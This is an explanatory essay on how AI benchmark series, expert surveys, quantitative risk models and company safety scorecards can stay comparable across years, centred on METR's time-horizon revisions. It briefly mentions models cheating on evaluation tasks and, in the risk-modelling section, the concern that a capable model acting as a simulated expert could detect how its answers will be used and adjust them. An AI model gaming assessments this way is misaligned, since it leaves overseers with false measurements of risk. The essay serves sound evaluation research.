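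Often nobody has defined what a test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, meaning whether each benchmark measures what it claims to. Around half rested on a vague or contested definition. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell a real difference from chance. Vague definitions are the worse problem for a yearly series, because if the builders of a reasoning test never wrote down what reasoning covers, their successors cannot choose harder questions of the same kind.

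### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known series that has had to deal with all of these problems. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, a scale with no ceiling because there is always a longer task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

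METR first pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. A model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

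Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours and β = 1 should succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 instead, the model reaches 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less. Models with the same horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

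The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time AI agents spend on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. METR's page for the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Almost all the test tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work.

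In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Version 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* changed the tasks and the testing platform at the same time. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and revised the definition or human completion time of another 53. The other 102 original tasks carried over unchanged and make up less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of these.

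METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It could no longer access some of the others, and some were too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR ran the new tasks on two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the old platform before OpenAI withdrew them.

The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. If a government had been trying to see whether a new law had slowed AI down, a change of that size from the test alone would have hidden most of the law's effect.

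METR's comparison gives old and new horizons for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

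When American health statisticians changed their classification of deaths, they multiplied the old figure for each cause by a comparability ratio. Using a single ratio for all AI models fails because the ratio varies widely between them. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, close to 1, but multiplying by it would turn the old figure for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 into 8.2 minutes, when the new test gives 3.6, and the old figure for GPT-5 into 133 minutes, when the new test gives 214. A more serious problem is that a single factor can't change the growth rate, which is what people want to know, because it moves every point on a logarithmic chart by the same distance.

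The slope changed because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 21 months later, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old test and 59-fold on the new one. Both figures are for the same two models, so the difference can't come from METR having dropped some models from the comparison.

METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days with either version. This match is less reassuring than it looks, because METR had no new estimates for the three earliest models and used the old ones in both calculations.

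METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It also thinks the new suite is better and worth the small change in what it measures. Both views seem right, but a written rule for choosing tasks (a set number from each field and of each length) would have made the next change much easier to interpret.

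The platform turned out to matter less than the tasks. METR moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. For three models it ran both sets of tasks on both platforms:

| Horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
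| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing only the platform lowered the horizon on the old tasks by 17%, while keeping Vivaria and changing only the tasks raised it by 23%. The platform made almost no difference on the new tasks. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on the old tasks under Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools happened to suit those models. Some of the other differences are surely noise. METR can attribute most of the break to the tasks because it changed one thing at a time, the same design NAEP used in 1988.

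The two versions also share data, so if both show exponential growth, their agreement is partly due to the overlap and proves less than agreement between independent tests would. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's published data, counts 155 tasks and 1,707 individual runs that appear in both versions.

### A correction and a new suite

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every fitted curve a little too shallow. The error had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, METR explained in a research note later that month. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes in January and is now about 294 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file.

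This kind of change does no lasting damage to a series. METR had kept the result of every run, so it could recalculate all the horizons with the corrected method, and outsiders could check them. A change of tasks can do lasting damage, because old models have to be run on the new tasks and many are no longer available.

The suite of 228 tasks was wearing out by then. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also noted that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

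A new suite followed in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the more open-ended tasks METR added. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

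Plotting the 27 hours on the same line as the 12 hours from February would be a mistake, because it would suggest that progress slowed sharply in 2026, and METR's own trend shows no such slowdown. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months is little more than one doubling. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours should have become about 68. Either the February figure was too high, which its wide interval easily allows, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, and probably both are true.

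Doubling times also depend on the period measured. On version 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between them. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether growth has sped up, because that would require estimates with the same starting date and the same tasks.

### What survives other assumptions

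Several people have reanalysed METR's data with different analytical choices and found similar growth rates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used a different statistical model on version 1.1 and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days.

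The horizons are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. METR averages only the successful times, and the people who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every task length by the same number doesn't change the growth rate.

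An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though outsiders cannot test this without more data from METR. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

In a research note, METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered performance was strictly better than the real one. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so a few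 such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line later. Near the end of the suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, the horizon partly measures how often a model fails trivial ones.

METR also checked for leaked answers by dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, since most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks of a type the model is unusually good at. If so, a few tasks can change a horizon by 40% even when no answers have leaked.

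In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated the relationship from the data instead. It is close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures, though the gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

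The same multiple can therefore mean different amounts of progress. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A policy that started when the best models were leaving the flat stretch would have seemed to slow progress. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line.

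The reanalysis on trajectories fitted four models of growth that describe the past equally well but diverge widely afterward. Evaluators usually estimate what would have happened without a law by extending the earlier trend, so their estimate would depend on which model they chose.

All these reanalyses use METR's tasks, so a trend that is stable across them could still change with a different suite. The change to version 1.1 shortened the doubling time by 21%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations, and METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

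### Linking tests on a common scale

School testers have a standard tool for joining tests with different questions. Item response theory gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and places both on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1+exp(−a(θ−b)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. If θ equals b, the probability is 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR takes the difficulty of a task from human working time, however, whereas item response theory normally estimates it from the results.

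Two tests can share a scale if some tasks appear in both (anchor tasks) or some models take both (anchor models). In an invented example with a = 1 throughout, an old model has an ability of 1 on the old test's scale. It solves 27% of the tasks in a new test, which puts their difficulty at 2. A new model, which never took the old test, solves 73% of them, so its ability is 3. The formula then predicts that the new model would have solved 95% of old tasks with a difficulty of 0, compared with 73% for the old model.

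A single anchor model can fix only the position of the new scale. The new scale may also be stretched, and finding that out takes at least two anchors with different abilities. METR's seven models show why this matters. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their old and new horizons gives roughly

new horizon = 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both in minutes. The exponent of 1.26 is the stretch, and it matches the change in the doubling time, since 165 divided by 131 is also 1.26. This link predicts about 5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and about 170 for GPT-5. That is much better than the single factor, but the new test gave 3.6 and 214. For Claude Opus 4.5 it predicts about 440, when the new test gave 320. With only seven models, it is hard to know how much of the remaining error is chance.

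The method probably overstates some of the improvement in new models. It assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all, apart from differences in overall ability. But models differ in what they are good at, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on the machine-learning tasks showed. If developers mainly improve models in areas where a computer can check the answer, old anchor tasks from those areas will make new models look better at everything else than they are.

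Anchors can also wear out. If the answers to an anchor task leak between two editions, new models will do better on it, and the linking will overestimate the difficulty of the rest of the new test and therefore the ability of every new model. Anchor tasks should be secret and free of faults, and there should be enough of them to drop any whose difficulty seems to have shifted. Models with open weights are safer anchors than models a developer can withdraw.

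The tests must overlap in difficulty too. If a 2023 model fails every task in a 2026 suite, testers learn only that the suite is too hard for it. They therefore have to link each suite to the next while some models still get middling scores on both, and build a long series from these links. Errors accumulate with each link. If each link is typically off by 20% and the errors are independent, a chain of five links is typically off by about 50%.

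The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability figure and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. No model has to take every test. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through models in between that took both the older tests and the newer ones. When a benchmark saturates and no longer separates the best models, newer benchmarks are used to separate them.

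This makes the index much more durable than any single test. But it measures whatever its benchmarks have in common, and that depends on which benchmarks people happened to build and run. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. Those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. An index with more tests of such tasks could show a slower trend. A regulator who wanted to track a specific ability, such as helping with biological weapons, would need a separate scale built from tests of that ability.

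### The missing unit

Scales like this have no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding ten to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore has to choose the numbers on its scale by convention. Critics go further and argue that benchmark results can only rank models. On their view, a model that gains ten points may have improved a great deal or hardly at all, so a chart of such scores cannot show whether progress is speeding up.

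One response is to tie the scale to something outside the test. METR's horizon is measured in hours of human work, which anybody can understand. But *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, cautions that such horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found also shows that an hour of human work does not represent a fixed amount of difficulty for AI. After rescaling, their unitless estimates of the models' abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of hours.

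Another reply is that the arbitrary unit matters less than it seems, as long as it stays fixed. With a = 1, a gain of one point multiplies the odds of success on any task by 2.7, wherever the model started. Testers can check this prediction on held-back tasks. The prediction assumes a logistic curve, though, and another curve could fit the same results but space the models differently.

For judging policy, it is probably safest to avoid the unit and report the chance of success on tasks that people care about. Nguyen and Fithian chart each model's estimated probability of solving tasks of a fixed length, such as one hour or four. Saying that this year's best model solves 70% of a fixed set of four-hour tasks, up from 40% last year, doesn't require assuming that the steps on a scale are equal. This measure stops being useful once models solve nearly all the tasks, so a testing body would want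 to use several task lengths at once.

### Recording the conditions

Even the same set of tasks gives different results under different conditions. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by first trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks. At this stage it also fixes faults that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It limits the time and the amount of text the model may process, checks whether those limits were too tight, and has people review runs in which the model may have cheated.

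This arguably breaks Beaton's rule every time. A fixed scaffold would be easier to repeat, but it would favour models that suited it, and GPT-2 could not have used a modern one. METR keeps the effort constant and lets the software vary. This is better for estimating what a model could do for a skilled user, but worse for separating improvements in models from improvements in scaffolds. A yearly series could include one run on a fixed scaffold and another on the best available.

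Computing budgets also make scores hard to compare from year to year. Models often do better when they can work for longer, so a score means little unless the amount of computing is reported too. A fixed dollar budget buys more computing each year as prices fall, so testers should record both the cost and the amount of text processed.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on a test in which two OpenAI models had to break into the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. Much depends on the test conditions, however. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error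 had given the models more initial access than the institute intended.

The institute disclosed the error, which anyone repeating the test needs to know about. If the institute fixes it and next year tests a slightly stronger model that gets in on only seven runs out of ten, readers who don't know about the earlier starting access would see a fall in hacking ability, and perhaps a success for whatever policy came into force in between. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds only if the older model had the same access. The institute could measure the error's effect by running the same models with and without the extra access, much as METR did with its two platforms.

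Tests run with a model's safeguards on and tests run with them off measure different things. With safeguards off, a test measures what the model is able to do, which is what matters if someone steals it or gets around its protections, while with safeguards on, it measures what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. A law that made developers strengthen their safeguards might cut the second figure to nearly zero without changing the first, so an institute that only tested with safeguards off could not detect the law's effect. If it tested with safeguards on one year and off the next, it would report a jump in danger even if the models had not changed.

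## Repeating estimates that rest on human judgement

A test can show that a model is able to break into a company network, but someone still has to judge how much danger that adds. Some researchers ask experts for an overall estimate. Others combine many smaller expert estimates in a mathematical model of an attack, or grade AI companies on what they promise and disclose. These methods measure expert belief, modelled risk and company practice, not harm that has already happened. They are all hard to repeat because the judges, the questions or the scoring rules change between editions.

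### Surveys that draw new people each time

AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had estimated.

The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys gave researchers a reason to change their minds, but AI Impacts also changed whom it asked. It contacted authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023. Only about 17% replied in 2022 and 15% in 2023, so a small change in who answered could move the result. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but it couldn't check whether those who replied held different opinions from those who didn't.

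Beliefs about extinction barely changed between the two surveys. AI Impacts asked participants one of three similar questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Two of these questions appeared in both years, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports very similar results for each. For one version, the 1,321 answers in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

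The steady answers are weak evidence that the shift in timing was real, because surveying a very different group of researchers would probably have changed both results. But people tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a median can stay at 5% even when many individual answers change.

Small differences in a question's wording can change estimates more than a year of new developments does. The same 2023 survey also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job, so the two questions describe nearly the same event. Yet the answers are 69 years apart, about five times the shift between 2022 and 2023.

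The format of the answer can matter even more. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". Many respondents evidently had no particular number in mind. No plausible policy would change beliefs by that much, so switching formats between editions of a survey would hide any effect a policy had.

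When a survey question is reused, several things usually change at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk, using an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Their question also included an extra remark about AI development being "unimpeded". The paper lists all of these as likely reasons for the gap, but its data can't separate their effects.

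If a question has to change, the survey team can measure the effect of the wording by giving the old and new versions to randomly chosen halves of the same sample, as NAEP did with its reading test. Changes in analysis are easier to correct. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of its 2023 survey along with the code, so anyone can apply the same method to several editions.

### Panels that follow the same people

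The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

Repeating a survey with new people can give a different result from asking the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, not significantly different from the result of AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The team also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016, and the combined forecast of that group had moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. Either result could be misleading, because people who answer twice may be unusual and newcomers to a fast-growing field may be more optimistic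 about it than those who joined earlier.

A survey team has to know who answered both times to tell whether estimates changed because experts changed their minds or because different experts took part. If 100 experts are surveyed in each of two years about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and 60 of them take part both times, the team needs to know which 60.

| Group | Number of people | Average in year 1 | Average in year 2 |
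|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in both years | 60 | 8% | 10% |
| Left after year 1 | 40 | 13% | – |
| Joined in year 2 | 40 | – | 5% |
| Whole sample each year | 100 | 10% | 8% |

The published average falls by two percentage points, which looks as if experts have become less worried. The calculation has two parts:

changed minds = 0.6 × (10 − 8) = +1.2 points

changed membership = 0.4 × (5 − 13) = −3.2 points

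The people who stayed became more worried, and the whole fall came from replacing pessimists with optimists. However, the membership figure may also include newcomers' changes of mind during the year, since nobody asked them in year 1. The arithmetic works only for means, but a team that publishes medians can still give the median for the 60 people who stayed, in both years.

Asking the same panel every year has its own problems. Members drop out, perhaps because they no longer take the risk seriously. Those who stay may remember their last answer and stick close to it, or learn so much from regular forecasting that they stop resembling other experts. One solution is to replace a fixed share of the panel each year. New and old members then answer the same question at the same time, and comparing their answers shows whether the old members have drifted away from other experts.

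The same answers can also look different depending on how a report describes them. LEAP asked experts to predict what share of its panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each of several scenarios. On average, they predicted 23% for the rapid progress scenario. The institute's report first presented such answers as probabilities, but the institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

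An expert could feel certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. If a later edition instead asked for the probability of rapid progress and got 35%, the increase from 23% would not show that experts had come to think rapid progress more likely.

### How a quantitative risk model works

Asking for one overall number makes it hard to see why experts disagree. The research organisation SaferAI breaks the question into smaller ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*:

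1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The categories allow 560 combinations, from which the researchers selected nine scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, based on past attacks, statistics and expert review.
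4. Choose key risk indicators. Here they are scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how AI would change each factor. They consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty and assume each time that this is the hardest task a model can solve. Joining up their answers gives a curve that converts a test score into, for example, a chance of success.
6. Run a simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that the expert considers plausible, and calculates the yearly damage. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of possible losses.

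An invented scenario shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $67.5 million | 3.4 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples. Errors multiply in the same way, so if experts overestimate each of the four factors by 20%, the damage estimate is about twice as high as it should be.

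Experts seem to pay attention to individual numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a wrong number about familiar attacks is much easier than estimating how future AI will change those attacks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

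### Running the model again

SaferAI's method suits a yearly series because the curves do not have to change. Next year's team can test the newest AI model, look up its score on the old curves and run the simulation again. For the result to reflect only the new test score, the team has to keep several things fixed:

- the scenarios and the estimates for attackers without AI
- the test tasks, the scaffold and the rule for when a model counts as able to solve a task (here, more than nine times out of ten)
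- the experts' answers, and therefore the curves
- the way the simulation draws and combines values

Changes to the list of scenarios are easy to overlook. A team that went from nine scenarios to twelve and added up the estimated damage would report a higher total even if AI had not changed.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues rejected tests scored by another AI system, because changing that system would invalidate the old results. They also required tests that were not yet saturated, but a curve is no help once scores reach its end. Getting expert answers for a replacement test is laborious, since one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. It would take less work to ask the original experts about both tests while those experts are still available.

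Frozen curves also become outdated. If banks improve their defences, an AI model with the same test score can do less damage than before. It is therefore worth running the risk model twice each year, once with the old curves and once with updated ones. Suppose last year's estimate was $50 million, and this year's test score gives $80 million on the old curves and $60 million on the updated ones. More capable AI then accounts for a $30 million increase, and the experts' revised judgement for a $20 million decrease. Comparing only the headline figures would show a $10 million increase and hide both effects.

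The revised judgement might reflect a change of experts rather than better defences, so the panel's membership matters too. Nine experts gave the human estimates, for only one of the nine risk models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates varied more as the test tasks became harder. The curves are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which a future edition would have to assess.

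Because experts are scarce, SaferAI also used a language model to simulate five invented cybersecurity experts. The model's probability estimates were close to the human ones. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, and so was its estimate of total risk, and the gap widened for harder tasks. A team that used people one year and a language model the next would probably report a fall in risk that had not happened. A team can easily rerun the same model each year, but only until its developer withdraws it.

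Comparing the risk models' predictions with real attacks would help test them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly statistics show no rise, something in the model is probably wrong. One model predicts many more ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. Even if they noticed the increase, it would be hard to tell which AI system was responsible, because AI systems and attacks change at the same time.

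Another approach is to replace precise figures with broad bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this for likelihood and severity, for example with one band for each factor of ten. Two teams are more likely to agree on a band than on a number, which helps replication. But bands are poor at showing change. If a band runs from $100 million to $1 billion, a rise from $110 million to $900 million does not show up at all, while a much smaller rise from $90 million to $110 million moves the estimate into a higher band.

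### What risk modellers disagree about

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. In it, Jackson, Raman and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with their own earlier proposal, which uses a network of linked probabilities to judge whether a threat has crossed a threshold. Developers of both methods helped write the paper, so it is not an independent assessment of either.

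Participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can show which step of an attack AI helps with most, but many participants doubted that the available data could support one. Adding factors also adds relationships between them, from 10 pairs with five factors to 45 pairs with ten. Most current models treat factors as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

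The experts did not agree on the best structure for a model either, and results from different structures are hard to compare. Participants increasingly favoured using several models side by side. Two models might give different estimates of the damage in dollars but the same answer about which countermeasure would help most, which may be all a government needs to know. For a yearly series, the set of models would have to stay the same, since replacing a model that gives high estimates with one that gives low estimates would lower the average even if the risk had not changed.

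Some participants worried that nobody had properly validated simulated experts, while others saw few alternatives because so few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Asking AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is also circular. A more capable model might detect how its answers will be used and adjust them. If so, replacing the estimator with a newer model could change the results for reasons unrelated to risk.

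Validation is the hardest problem, since there are no past AI catastrophes to check predictions against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's prediction for that step. This seems the most promising idea in the paper, though a risk model can be right about each step and still be wrong about how many people will attempt an attack.

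The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update models. Participants generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update, and that a fixed calendar was not enough. Updating in response to evidence helps keep a model accurate, but irregular updates make it hard to compare one year with the next. A team could get both accuracy and comparability by running a frozen version every December and updating a second version whenever necessary.

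### Scoring what companies do

Scorecards turn company policies and disclosures into numbers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses and gives one point for each yes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collects evidence on a few dozen indicators for its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts then gives each company letter grades in six areas.

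In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria, each scored on seven levels from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Criteria have different weights within each area, and the overall score is the average of the four area scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

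These scores rate a company's written commitments, whether or not it keeps them. The researchers note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying report its framework had promised. A company that broke detailed promises could score well, and a company with careful practices would score badly if its document was vague.

Scorecards can also give different results because they use different evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also considers evidence such as published safety research. Both rankings could be right, but comparing one scorecard's figure for 2024 with another's for 2025 would not show a trend.

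### What changed between editions

The Transparency Index kept its 100 questions from 2023 to 2024 but changed how it collected the answers. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked developers to submit reports, and some disclosed information they had not published before. The number of developers also rose from 10 to 14. Some of the rise in the average score, from 37 to 58, surely came from asking developers to submit reports.

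For 2025, the researchers revised the questions, adding some about how developers acquire data, use customer data and monitor their models. They also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average fell to 40. Developers may well have become more secretive, but the harder questions and less open newcomers would have lowered the average anyway.

The AI Safety Index changed even more. It covered six companies and 42 indicators in December 2024, seven companies and 33 indicators in July 2025, and eight companies and 35 indicators in December 2025. Its panel of graders also changed. Neither index seems to have published a full set of old scores recalculated under its new rules, so readers can't tell how much of a change in scores comes from what the companies did.

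SaferAI's scores have a similar break. Its first ratings, from 2024, covered everything a company had published, while the new ones cover only safety frameworks. Narrowing the scope was reasonable because large companies publish more and would otherwise have an advantage, but it means the 2024 scores can't serve as a starting point for the new series. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that others can track progress.

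### Agreement between raters

Two people can apply the same written rule differently. In the 65-criterion assessment, a company scores 25% on a criterion it has "partially addressed" and 50% on one it has "moderately addressed". Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary is not always sharp. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, and two more checked the results until few disagreements remained. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can challenge any of them, but it does not report how often two people working separately would have chosen the same score.

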